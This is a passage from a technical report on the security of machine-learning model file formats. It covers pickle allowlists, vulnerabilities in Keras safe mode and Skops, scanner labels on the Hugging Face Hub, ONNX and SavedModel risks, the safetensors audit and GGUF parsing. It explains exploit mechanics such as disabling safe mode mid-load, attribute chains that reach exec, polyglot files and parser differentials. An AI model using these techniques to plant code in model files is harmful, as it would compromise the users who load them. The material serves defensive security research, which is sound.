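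This attack works without calling a forbidden function. An allowlist limits which functions a file can call, but the permitted functions and the interpreter's own opcodes must still handle malformed input safely. Both safetensors and PyTorch have to compare declared sizes with real ones, which safetensors can do with a few lines of arithmetic. PyTorch must also restrict what each opcode may do to each type of object.

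There appears to be no later advisory about the `weights_only` mode as of early December 2026. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report a bypass, but it requires replacing an allowlisted library in the victim's Python environment. An attacker who controls only the model file can't do that, so the bypass is not a failure of the loader on the terms set out earlier. The researchers recommend that security tools check whether the environment is intact.

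Older copies of PyTorch remain a practical problem. Debian's security tracker page *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two of the Linux distribution's releases as vulnerable. These packages, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, include the restricted unpickler but not the latest fix. PyTorch's official documentation once described the weights-only option as safe. In October 2025, between the two disclosures, the developers described its limitations in the project's security policy and in the loading function's documentation, according to the change history of PyTorch's source code.

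### The models it refuses

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the allowlist rejects models that people use. They took the 1,500 most popular Hub repositories that contained only pickle models and could analyse 1,426. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model used a callable that PyTorch's default list doesn't permit. Users downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study. Only 36 different callables caused the rejections, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's transformers.

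A longer list would help, but 36 callables is still a lot to review, and a general-purpose function that is harmless in one model may be useful to an attacker in another. Some libraries turn the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its models contain classes outside the list. One of those models, which finds names in English text, had over a million downloads. Its users have to rely on scanners instead, and the Hub's pickle scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious, even though Kellas and colleagues inspected the model and found it benign.

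This makes the 15.4% a security problem as well as an inconvenience. A user whose model won't load can convert it, approve each missing callable, or disable the check, and disabling the check is the quickest.

### PickleBall's separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to give each library its own allowlist. A person loading a flair model already knows which class of object to expect, and the library's source code shows what that class contains. PickleBall derives a policy from this source code by static analysis, meaning that it examines the code without running it:

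1. It starts with the class of the model.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function that the method returns. It then queues the types of that function's arguments for analysis.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the file to import it, and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. It takes the next class and repeats these steps until the queue is empty.

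The analysis can allow more than a model needs, so the policy lists imports and calls separately, and a file can call only a few of the things it can import. The tested models came from 16 libraries and used between 3 and 63 different imports per library. The policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports each, but only 61 to 64 calls.

Python lets a program add attributes of any type to an object at any time, so the analysis can miss something a legitimate model needs. PickleBall therefore replaces an object from a forbidden import with an empty stub and raises an error only if something later uses the stub. Twelve flair models contained training records of types the analysis had missed, but they still loaded and worked because making predictions didn't use those records.

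Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's option and two scanners on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. ModelTracer, a scanner by Casey and colleagues, runs the file and monitors its system calls.

| Defence | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 | 157 |
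| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the benign models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's option. The team deliberately chose libraries that add attributes to standard classes, which partly explains why PyTorch's refusal rate is much higher here than in the survey of repositories. PyTorch's 95 refusals all came from four libraries. Of PickleBall's 51 refusals, 44 were YOLO models, mostly because the saved files and the library used different names for the same classes.

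ModelScan missed nine malicious models. Five used callables that weren't on its denylist, three loaded another payload while running, and one had code after a STOP opcode, where ModelScan stopped reading. ModelTracer checked for only four kinds of system call, so it missed attacks that read or wrote files.

PickleBall had a perfect score against 84 models labelled malicious, but Qin and colleagues later examined one by hand and in a sandbox and concluded that it was benign. The other 83 relied on callables that no PickleBall policy permits, so the evaluation didn't test what an attacker could do with the permitted ones.

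PickleBall added an average of 2.62% to loading time compared with the pure-Python version of pickle, not the optimised C version. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library's developers would need to do it only when their code changed. The prototype needed manual edits to the source code of five of the 16 libraries, which is probably a bigger obstacle to adoption than its speed.

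### Restriction or replacement?

The documentation for *B614*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, presents `weights_only=True` and safetensors as safe alternatives to ordinary loading. It says the PyTorch option ensures that "only torch.Tensor objects are loaded", but the option also permits several other types and calls some functions. Both vulnerabilities came after the option's developers had set out to make it safe.

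The case for restricting pickle is still strong when the files already exist. Restriction needs no cooperation from whoever uploaded the model, and current PyTorch applies it even for users who know nothing about pickle. A restricted unpickler can also load some training checkpoints that would take extra work to save as tensors. An up-to-date one protects users much better than a scanner does, and is the sensible tool for reading an old pickle to convert it.

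Pickle offers little benefit for a new file that contains only weights. A restricted unpickler can load the table of tensors safely only if its allowlist, opcode checks and choice of loader are all correct. Safetensors can store the same table without an interpreter. Its parser could still have a memory bug, but it has no list of safe functions that someone must maintain and that users can weaken by adding to it.

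Even with a correct allowlist, an attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted calls or giving them unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's option, but they could not rule one out.

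## Are data formats that also describe the model's architecture safe?

Several formats try to save a complete model, as pickle can, but without needing an interpreter. They describe the architecture, which safetensors leaves out, in JSON or in protocol buffers, a compact binary notation for structured data. Neither notation contains instructions, but this does not guarantee that the files are as safe as tensor files. Keras and Skops, a library for sharing models built with the machine learning library scikit-learn, both based their protection partly on the assumption that it does.

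Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano examined the source code of both libraries by hand. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a file run arbitrary code when someone loaded it.

### Why JSON is not enough

Suppose a JSON model file contains the class name `Dense` and the number 64. Parsing the file is harmless, since the parser returns only a string and a number. The model loader then has to find something called `Dense` and build it with 64 units. For the same JSON, the risk depends on how the loader looks up the name. If it uses a fixed table of layers, the file's author can choose only from that table, but if it searches every Python module on the machine, the author can choose any function in those modules, as with pickle's GLOBAL opcode.

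A file written in a data notation can therefore still select the objects that a loader builds, as Keras and Skops files do. Their safety depends on the checks the loader makes while it turns names into objects. Five of the six vulnerabilities came from a missing or skipped check, and the sixth came from a fallback to a different loader.

### Three ways around Keras's safe mode

A .keras file is a ZIP archive that contains the weights and a file called config.json, which lists the layers and how they connect. Most layers are standard classes that come with Keras. The main exception is the Lambda layer, which wraps a Python function written by the model's author. Keras can save that function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code, so a file with a Lambda layer may contain executable code inside its JSON. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described this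 as a common weakness in systems that package data with code. In 2023, Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which is on by default and blocks such functions.

Before the Milan group's work, nobody had officially registered a vulnerability in safe mode, but this was weak evidence that it was secure. In January 2025 Keras's developers had quietly fixed a rarely used way of loading weights that allowed pickles. Someone had reported the problem on a bug bounty site almost a year earlier, apparently without success.

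The first vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, needed no Lambda layer. Each entry in config.json gives a module and a class name, and Keras imported the module and looked up the name. If the name belonged to an ordinary function, Keras treated the function as a layer without further checks. Keras connects layers by calling each one on the output of the previous one, so it called the function with inputs that the file specified. An attacker could name a standard-library function that starts other programs. This is essentially the `exec` attack on pickle with JSON in place of opcodes. Keras 3.9 fixed the vulnerability in March 2025 by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

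Those trusted modules contained functions useful to an attacker. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name, without any bytecode. The researchers used this to call the internal function that changes Keras's global settings and turn off safe mode while the file was still loading. The rest of the file could then load whatever code it contained. The developers responded by requiring that any object from a trusted module belong to a class designed for saving, and by blocking several internal functions by name. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) lists versions before 3.11.0 as vulnerable. A researcher at JFrog independently found a related attack, CVE-2025-8747, in which Keras's own functions download files of the attacker's choice. Keras's mistake was to trust whole modules, which PyTorch's `weights_only` list avoids by naming individual callables.

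CVE-2025-9905 was simple to exploit. Keras used to save whole models in HDF5 files, usually ending in .h5, and can still load them. If a program loaded one with `safe_mode=True`, Keras didn't pass the setting to the older loading code, so the code in any Lambda layer ran. The documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer format, but Keras gave no warning when it ignored the setting. According to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

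### Google's answer and Keras's patch

Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports for Keras, marked the HDF5 problem "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, a barrier that should hold against a deliberate attacker. The team wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", and added that "models are code". It also said it did not speak for Keras's developers and referred the researchers to them.

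Keras's developers patched the flaw anyway. The advisory had suggested raising an error when someone used safe mode with an HDF5 file, but version 3.11.3 went further and applied the Lambda restrictions to the old format.

The patch was worth making, since plenty of people will load strangers' models whatever Google's team advises, and it removed an attack that took almost no skill. Google's scepticism has held up well too. Later flaws have mostly involved other layers that load something of their own:

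- A layer for embedding PyTorch models accepted a pickle stored as text in config.json and loaded it with PyTorch's restrictions turned off, even in safe mode. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) traces this to versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, so the release that fixed one bypass also contained another.
- A layer for embedding TensorFlow models loaded them from a location given in the file. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) records that this worked in version 3.13.0 despite safe mode, and that the attacker's code ran when the victim used the model.
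- The check on Lambda layers treated an unset safe mode as if the user had turned it off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) explains that this affected programs that rebuilt layers directly, without first turning safe mode on. Versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 fixed it.

Users also have to install the patches. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads of Keras in the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0. The new version was downloaded most, but the next two most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. An unknown share of such downloads comes from automated systems, so the counts are a rough guide to what people run.

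### What Skops checked and what it used

A Skops file is also a ZIP archive, with a JSON file that describes a model as a tree of nodes. Skops trusts some types by default. Before loading a file, the user calls a function that lists any other types in it, then reviews the list and approves the types that seem safe. This review protects the user only if the names on the list match what the loader uses, and in two cases they didn't.

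One kind of node calls functions from `operator`, a standard Python module. Skops validated the module and function names given in the file, but then ignored the module name and always took the function from `operator`. An attacker could write a module name that looked like part of scikit-learn, and the user would approve it while the loader called a different function. This flaw, CVE-2025-54412, allowed an attack because `operator` includes a function that calls other functions.

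CVE-2025-54413 concerned nodes that fetch an attribute of an object. Skops checked the class that the file gave for the object, but not the object's real class or the attribute's name. A chain of these nodes could start from a harmless scikit-learn object and follow attributes until it reached Python's built-in functions, including `exec`.

Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws by making the validation consistent with the loader. The class in the file must now match the real object, the list shown to the user includes the attribute's name, and the module name for the first kind of node must be `operator`.

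The third Skops vulnerability, CVE-2025-54886, was in a tool that writes documentation pages for models. When the tool loaded a model file that was not a ZIP archive, it silently switched to Joblib, which uses pickle. A pickle file with a .skops extension therefore ran without any of Skops's checks. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to explicitly permit the switch to Joblib.

### How the Hub labelled the exploits

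Several weeks after the six vulnerabilities became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded undisguised, working exploits for all of them to the Hub, with Hugging Face's permission. For comparison, they added Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one, or none. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, found no issue in any of the files, and picklescan classified every one as "not a pickle". The other two scanners gave more varied results.

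| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function used as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode switched off | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda in HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, attribute chain | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Skops, misleading module name | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
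| Pickle with a .skops name | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda in .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The worst result is that the Hub labeled two Skops exploits "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format, which Hugging Face itself had introduced in 2022. The Hub displays the most severe label that any scanner returns, and it evidently treated "no issue" and "not a model" as safe. An "unsupported format" label would have been accurate and would have taken little effort to add.

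Picklescan missed the disguised pickle because of its name, and flagged the same file when the researchers uploaded it with the extension .pkl or .pt. The Hub also did poorly on Lambda layers, giving harmless and malicious ones the same overall label. The test used only 11 files, too few to establish error rates, but it shows that undisguised public exploits could get past the scanners.

### ONNX and SavedModel

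ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format for moving models between libraries. An ONNX file uses protocol buffers to store the weights and a computation graph, in which each step names an operator such as matrix multiplication. The operators come from a limited, predefined set, which makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. Scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. However, many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and the format is poorly suited to further training. Developers can add operators through external libraries, but anyone who installs such a library has to trust its code.

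SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, also stores a computation graph in protocol buffers, but TensorFlow's operators include `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, so a graph can read or overwrite files on the user's machine during a prediction. TensorFlow's security policy states that its models are programs and that users should assume an untrusted graph can execute arbitrary code. It recommends running such models in a sandbox and does not treat harm from them as a vulnerability. Like a malicious pickle, a malicious SavedModel therefore exploits the format's intended ability to execute code.

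Blocking the obvious operators would not be enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model, and sorted their abilities into five kinds, including file access and network messaging. They used 20 of the functions to build attacks that leaked files, exposed the user's IP address, ran arbitrary code and opened a command line. The Hub's checks, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) explains why such attacks are hard to spot. A scanner can easily flag `WriteFile`, but some functions meant for debugging or printing can also write files, and their names don't indicate this.

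These formats are easy to rank wrongly. A table in *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* (Thoemmes, 2024) lists ONNX as able to contain an exploit that runs during deserialization, and SavedModel as unable to. TensorFlow's policy suggests nearly the opposite ranking. The table may distinguish loading a model from using it, since SavedModel's operators can act later, during a prediction. But people load models in order to use them, so this distinction offers little protection.

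A better ranking of formats starts from what a file's creator can select. For example, XGBoost, a library for models made of many decision trees, has JSON files that contain almost everything needed to use a model, but no code. The library supplies the basic structure, which is the same for all its models.

| Format | Notation | What the file's author can select |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | JSON header and raw numbers | One of 20 number types for each tensor |
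| XGBoost's own format | JSON or a binary version of it | Values and settings for one kind of model |
| ONNX | Protocol buffers | Predefined operators, and data files in the model's folder |
| Keras in safe mode | JSON, with weights usually in HDF5 | Keras's saveable classes and any the user registers |
| Skops | JSON | Trusted types and any the user approves |
| SavedModel | Protocol buffers | TensorFlow operators, including file access |
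| Unrestricted pickle | Opcodes | Any callable on the machine |

The table applies only when each loader works as its developers intended, and ONNX's hasn't always done so. Large ONNX models keep some tensors in separate files, and the main file gives the path to each. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026), ONNX versions before 1.21.0 could follow a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another, and read data outside the model's folder. Version 1.21.0 also fixed a similar attack using hard links, which give an existing file a second name. According to ONNX's *External Data Security*, the loader also used to copy named fields from the file onto a Python object, so an attacker could overwrite attributes that Python uses internally. The loader now accepts only five field names.

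In their security assurance case, ONNX's developers aim for memory-safe parsing of untrusted files but exclude attacks that exhaust the machine's resources (ONNX, 2026). They do not yet consider their reference implementation safe for running untrusted models in production. Loading a file also doesn't automatically check that the model is valid. Other programs that run ONNX models need their own assurances.

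Because attacks can start from so many formats and functions, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring what a model does to the machine. The team's tool records system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and compares them with what is normal during loading, prediction or training. The team observed no missed attacks and no false alarms in tests on 77,974 models from the Hub, several hundred from an earlier dataset and 31 demonstration attacks, including four by Zhu and colleagues. The result is promising, but it comes from the tool's own designers, and a model that misbehaves only on particular inputs could still escape a test that doesn't supply them.

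### What practitioners believe

The Milan group surveyed practitioners to find out how they judge these risks, without telling them that the study was about security. The analysis covers only the 53 of the 62 people completing the survey who had experience loading or sharing models. Participants rated their comfort with four short loading scripts from 1 to 10 and explained any discomfort.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
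|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both scripts with the protection off allow arbitrary code execution, but far more participants worried about it in the Keras script. The wording probably explains part of this, because `safe_mode=False` reads like a warning and `weights_only=False` doesn't. The two protected scripts are harder to compare because the researchers told participants that the PyTorch option required a separate model definition, possibly from shared code, which gave them another reason to feel uneasy.

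With safe mode on, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about code execution, compared with four of the other 44 respondents. Of all 53, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. Some of that comfort is misplaced, since the Skops exploits were labeled "Safe".

Statistical tests indicate that the rise in comfort for each library is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample is small, and the 53 participants, recruited through social media and professional contacts, may not resemble practitioners in general. The survey also measured opinions about scripts, and people may behave differently when they need a particular model.

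### What follows for tensor-only formats

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee secure loading, but they leave the study of safetensors and GGUF to future research. Most of the flaws they found arose when a loader used names in a file to find Python objects. A safetensors loader never does this, so it is not open to those attacks. They also argue that the more a file can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whatever the notation, which favours tensor-only formats.

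The findings matter for the code used with a tensor file, because a program that builds objects from names in a configuration file can have the same flaw as Keras even if the weights are stored in safetensors.

A file that contains only weights can still be unsafe if its format allows other content. Keras can save weights alone in HDF5, but HDF5 lets a dataset take its contents from another file. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* describes malicious weight files that made Keras read other files on the victim's machine into the model's tensors. An attacker could then recover the data by querying the model or obtaining a copy that the victim had saved again. Safe mode did not cover weight loading, and the first fix missed a second HDF5 feature with the same effect. Safetensors locates each tensor by a pair of offsets within the same file, so an attacker cannot specify a path to another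 file.

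## What can a malformed safetensors header do?

Whoever writes a safetensors header chooses every length, shape and position in it, though the header can't name a function or another file. In early 2023 the library didn't check some of those numbers carefully enough. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted to make safetensors the default format for saved models, and hired Trail of Bits to examine the library first.

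Two Trail of Bits consultants reviewed the safetensors library from 20 to 24 March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none rated high. Trail of Bits delivered a draft on 27 March, checked Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April, and delivered the final version on 3 May.

| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
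|---|---|---|
| The loader doesn't compare tensor positions with the size of the data | Medium | Added the check |
| The calculation of a tensor's size can overflow | Medium | Added overflow checks |
| Too few tests use hostile files | Medium | Added tests |
| The loader doesn't compare a requested slice with the tensor's shape | Low | Added the check |
| JSON parsers disagree about repeated names | Low | Improved the documentation |
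| Python dependencies have no fixed versions | Low | Fixed the versions |
| The loader accepts tensors with no elements | Informational | Made a change, then reversed it |
| Saving a file can crash if the header can't become JSON | Informational | Removed the cause |
| The loader accepts infinite and undefined values | Informational | Documented this |
| The script for converting PyTorch files loads pickles without restriction | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation message |

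Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten as resolved, although for repeated names and infinite values, Hugging Face changed only the documentation.

The library's existing tests ran more than 87% of the lines in its core, but very few of them used a malformed file. The auditors added more tests, including one that generated 100 random sets of tensors, wrote each to a file and checked that reading it back gave the same tensors. To make this test pass, they had to assume rules missing from the format's documentation, such as that positions always fall inside the file.

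### Data after the last tensor

In March 2023 the loader checked that each tensor started where the previous one ended, but not that the last tensor ended at the end of the file. It would have accepted the earlier 142-byte example with a thousand extra bytes added to the end.

Those extra bytes could be a complete file in another format. A .keras model is a ZIP archive, and programs that open ZIP archives look for the index at the end of the file and can ignore whatever comes before it. An attacker could therefore append a backdoored Keras model to a harmless safetensors model. A reviewer's tool might open the combined file as safetensors and approve it, and another program might then load the Keras model. The auditors built working polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format, by combining safetensors with each of Keras, ZIP, PDF, and TFRecords, a format TensorFlow uses for datasets.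 They distributed the four files inside the PDF of their findings, which is also a valid ZIP archive.

Appending works only with formats that tolerate unrelated data at the front. Many other formats begin with a signature, and Dahlgren and colleagues describe how to imitate one with the length field. A safetensors file begins with N, the length of its header, so an attacker can choose an N whose bytes match the signature and then pad the header with spaces to that length.

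The header size limit of 100,000,000 blocks much of this. But it doesn't block a file that starts with the four-byte ZIP signature followed by four zero bytes, which gives N = 67,324,752. GGUF's signature and version number together would give an N of about 14 billion, which is over the limit, so no file can be valid as both safetensors and GGUF, the two main weights-only formats. The auditors advised Hugging Face to remember this side effect if it ever raised the limit.

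The missing check also let the loader accept files that were too short. A header could describe tensors whose data was absent, and the loader would crash only when a program tried to read one of those tensors.

Hugging Face fixed both problems by adding the rule that the last tensor must end at the last byte of the file.

An attacker can still create a polyglot file under this rule, although Hugging Face says in the library's documentation that the rule "prevents the creation of polyglot files". An attacker who writes the header can declare the appended ZIP archive as one more tensor of 8-bit integers. Every byte then belongs to a tensor, the positions in the header are consistent, and a ZIP program can still find the archive's index at the end of the file. The rule does force the attacker to list the extra data in the header, where a tool with a list of the tensors the architecture needs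 can detect one that doesn't belong.

### A shape that multiplies to zero

The March 2023 loader also lacked the overflow check described earlier. When a tensor's size did not fit in 64 bits, the loader kept only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴.

Suppose a header describes a tensor of 32-bit numbers with two dimensions of 2³² (4,294,967,296) each, and gives its position as [0,0]. The loader would have calculated:

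1. The number of elements is 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴, which leaves a remainder of 0.
2. The size is 0 elements × 4 bytes = 0 bytes.
3. The end position minus the start position is also 0 bytes, so the shape and the position agree.

According to the header, the tensor has about 18 quintillion elements, but the file contains none of them. The loader would still have accepted the file. A program that then tried to read part of the tensor would have calculated a position far outside the data and crashed.

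The library is written in Rust, which normally detects such overflows in the builds developers use for testing but, by default, not in the optimised release builds that users install. The checked multiplication that Hugging Face added works in every build. The current loader multiplies the dimensions one at a time, so it returns an error when it reaches the second 2³². It also calculates sizes in bits, since some newer number types are narrower than a byte, and rejects any tensor that doesn't fill a whole number of bytes.

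The finding about slices was similar. A program can request part of a tensor, such as certain rows and columns, and the library did not check the request against the tensor's shape. Tensor "a" has two rows and two columns, stored one row after the other, so a request for the third number in its first row would have returned the first number of the second row. Other requests would have caused a crash. The program chooses the slice, so a file's author could cause either problem only by supplying a tensor smaller than the program expected.

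Hugging Face fixed this too, but the slicing code evidently needed more work. Ecosyste.ms' 2025 list, *huggingface/safetensors issues and pull requests*, includes a later crash in that code caused by an out-of-range index, and a proposal to return an error instead. Both entries were closed by 2025.

### Why these faults caused crashes

Rust checks each ordinary array index against the array's length while the program runs. If the index is too large, the program panics, meaning it stops before reading the memory. So in the examples above, the arithmetic could produce a wrong number, but the program could not use it to reach outside the tensor's data.

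In C or C++, the same mistakes could have led to memory corruption.

Dahlgren and colleagues found no code in the core library that opted out of Rust's protections, and only a little in the Python bindings, for memory mapping. They rated the library "strong" for memory safety and error handling. Other software that reads safetensors files lacks this protection unless it uses the same library or has equivalent checks.

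A crash can still deny service to other users. In one scenario from the audit, an attacker uploads a malformed model to the Hugging Face Hub, where the library panics while parsing it.

### One name for two tensors

JSON's standards don't specify what a parser should do if a name appears twice in an object. Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while buger/jsonparser, a popular Go parser, keeps the first. Two programs can therefore read different tensors from the same safetensors file, which is called a parser differential.

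Suppose "a" and "b" are tensors of 16 bytes each. The header places "a" at [0,16] and "b" at [16,32], then lists both names again with the positions swapped. A program that keeps the first entry for each name loads the tensors from their original positions, while one that keeps the last entry loads them swapped. In both cases the positions cover the data exactly, so checks on positions don't reveal the problem. An attacker could use such a file to show a working model to a safety check and a different one to the program that runs it.

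JSON parsers also disagree about very large numbers, special characters and infinite values. Such disagreements were a practical concern in 2023 because independent safetensors parsers already existed. One, written in Python, used either Python's own JSON parser or a faster alternative, and both accepted repeated names without a warning.

The auditors reported that Hugging Face's own library rejected such files because serde, the Rust package it uses to parse JSON, rejected them. The source code of safetensors 0.7.0 makes this doubtful. Serde rejects a repeated field in a fixed structure, such as two `dtype` fields in one tensor's entry. But the library collects the tensors in a hash map, a table with one entry per name, and when a name repeats, serde normally keeps the last entry. The loading code has no separate check for repeated tensor names, so it would probably accept the file above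 and load the swapped tensors.

Hugging Face responded to the finding by adding the ban on repeated names to the documentation, but this doesn't make any parser enforce it. Adding a check for repeated names to the loader would be a small change. The auditors also recommended publishing test files that every safetensors parser should accept or reject in the same way, which would help developers find differences between parsers themselves.

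### Why empty tensors stayed legal

A tensor with the shape [0,768] has no elements, so its data starts and ends at the same position. The auditors suggested rejecting such tensors, and also those with an empty shape, written [], which describes a single number. Hugging Face made the change and then reversed it, because PyTorch and other libraries produce tensors with no elements and the stricter loader would have rejected legitimate models. The documentation now permits both kinds of tensor.

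This decision was reasonable because an empty tensor is harmless if the loader calculates its size correctly, and the overflow fix prevents the loader from treating a huge tensor as empty.

The decision has a side effect, which *SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass*, a vulnerability report on a development version of 0.8.0, presents as a flaw. The loader accepts an empty tensor at [0,0] and a real one at [0,4], even though both start at the same position. This follows from the rule that each tensor starts where the previous one ended. The report also confirms that the loader rejects two real tensors that overlap, and it does not claim that the file could run code. At worst, the file could confuse another tool that assumes every tensor has its own starting position.

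### "Safe" and "weak"

EleutherAI announced the results under a headline calling safetensors "safe and ready to become the default", but the auditors rated the library's arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak". On their scale, "weak" means that they found many issues affecting the system's safety.

The announcement was mainly about whether a file could run its author's code, which was the reason for replacing pickle. The auditors found no way to do this through the safetensors loader. The library got weak ratings for arithmetic and data handling because it didn't check untrusted input sufficiently, which was expected to cause crashes and unreliable behaviour. Partly because of Rust, the careless arithmetic did not let an attacker run code. The ratings also describe the library as it was in March, before the fixes that the announcement took into account.

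The word "safe" still overstated the evidence. The audit took two person-weeks and covered one version of one library, and Trail of Bits warned readers not to treat its findings as a complete list. The announcement mentions that missing checks had allowed polyglots but leaves out the ratings. The companies published the full findings, so anyone could compare them with the announcement.

### What became of the larger advice

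Besides the individual fixes, Trail of Bits recommended two changes to the format itself. One was to replace the JSON header in a future version with a simple binary one, defined in Kaitai Struct, a language for describing file formats. Developers can generate parsers in many programming languages from one such description, which would remove most opportunities for parsers to read the same file differently. The other was to add a signature and a version number before safetensors became more widely used.

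Hugging Face has done neither. When safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, Hugging Face described a format that still has a JSON header and promised no breaking changes. It announced plans for faster loading and more number types, but didn't mention a new header, a signature or a version number. The documentation still leaves the details of acceptable JSON to serde's parser.

EleutherAI also promised in its announcement that version 1.0 of the library would come "in the near future". More than three years later, the newest Safetensors release listed is 0.9.0rc1, a test release from 24 September 2026.

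The auditors were right about the timing. If Hugging Face added a signature to the front of the file now, every existing loader would read it as the header length and most likely reject the file. Keeping the format stable avoids this problem, and the loader's checks deal with most of the practical risk, but developers of other parsers must still handle JSON's ambiguities themselves.

### Later claims of denial of service

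Most of the later claims about malformed headers come from bug bounty reports. Huntr's *New top bounty* offers up to $3,000 for flaws in model formats other than pickle. Participants often upload a demonstration file to the Hugging Face Hub with a description of the problem. These pages are claims, and none of those discussed here includes confirmation from the software's developers. The lack of an official vulnerability number doesn't prove a claim wrong, because Huntr says it can't confirm whether reports in this programme will receive one.

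PhonkAlphabet argues in *Vulnerability Report* that the 100-megabyte limit on headers is too loose. The library doesn't limit the number of tensors in a header, so an attacker could list 100,000 or more and make the parser use excessive time and memory. The report gives no measurements. A short entry for an empty tensor takes about 57 bytes, so 100,000 of them would take less than 6 megabytes, which a modern JSON parser can normally process in well under a second. The limit would allow about 1.7 million such entries, and the resulting table could take up several times as much memory as the text. That might matter on a small or heavily shared server, but it would need to be measured. Even without measurements, limiting the number of tensors, as the report suggests, would be a sensible precaution.

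Several other reports concern programs with their own safetensors parsers. *fastsafetensors header DoS* describes a file of about 80 bytes whose invalid number type causes an error in fastsafetensors, an alternative loader designed for speed. The program doesn't catch the error, so loading stops before it reads any tensor data. This could affect vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, if their operators have chosen fastsafetensors.

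Two similar reports involve headers that aren't valid JSON. *Malformed safetensors DoS PoC* concerns exllamav2 and *ollm (oLLM) header DoS* concerns oLLM, both programs that run language models. oLLM's parser reportedly fails on a file of only 13 bytes.

These claims are plausible and easy to test, but "crash" may overstate the harm. Hugging Face's library also raises an error for an invalid number type or invalid JSON, and refusing the file is correct. The harm depends on what the error interrupts. If a server loads one model when it starts, a bad file prevents it from starting, and the operator can choose another file. If a service loads customers' models in the same process that answers everyone's requests, an uncaught error could stop the service for every customer.

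Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, written for its broader programme on open-source software, similarly say that errors triggered in local libraries without networking components will probably count as informational. In the first half of 2026, the security company Snyk listed no known security issues for the safetensors package.

A service that accepts models from strangers can limit the damage without waiting for parser fixes. It can catch loading errors and load each model in a separate process with memory and time limits, so that a bad header stops only the job that tried to load it.

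## What changes when weight files are parsed in C or C++?

When a C program calculates a position outside an array, it normally reads or writes the memory there anyway, whereas a Rust program normally stops first. C treats an array as the address of its first element and keeps no record of how many elements follow. To reach element 1,000, the program multiplies 1,000 by the size of an element, adds the result to the address, and reads or writes whatever is there. C++ offers both unchecked and checked access, but programmers have to choose the checked kind.

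This matters for GGUF because llama.cpp is written in C and C++ and allocates and frees much of its memory by hand. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes it as the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects for running language models locally. A parsing mistake in llama.cpp can therefore affect users of these programs who have never heard of it.

### Following one count through the parser

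In January 2024, security teams at the data company Databricks and at Cisco independently found the same flaw in the GGUF parser. Archibald's post *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes the Databricks findings, and Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_kv heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes those of Cisco's research group.

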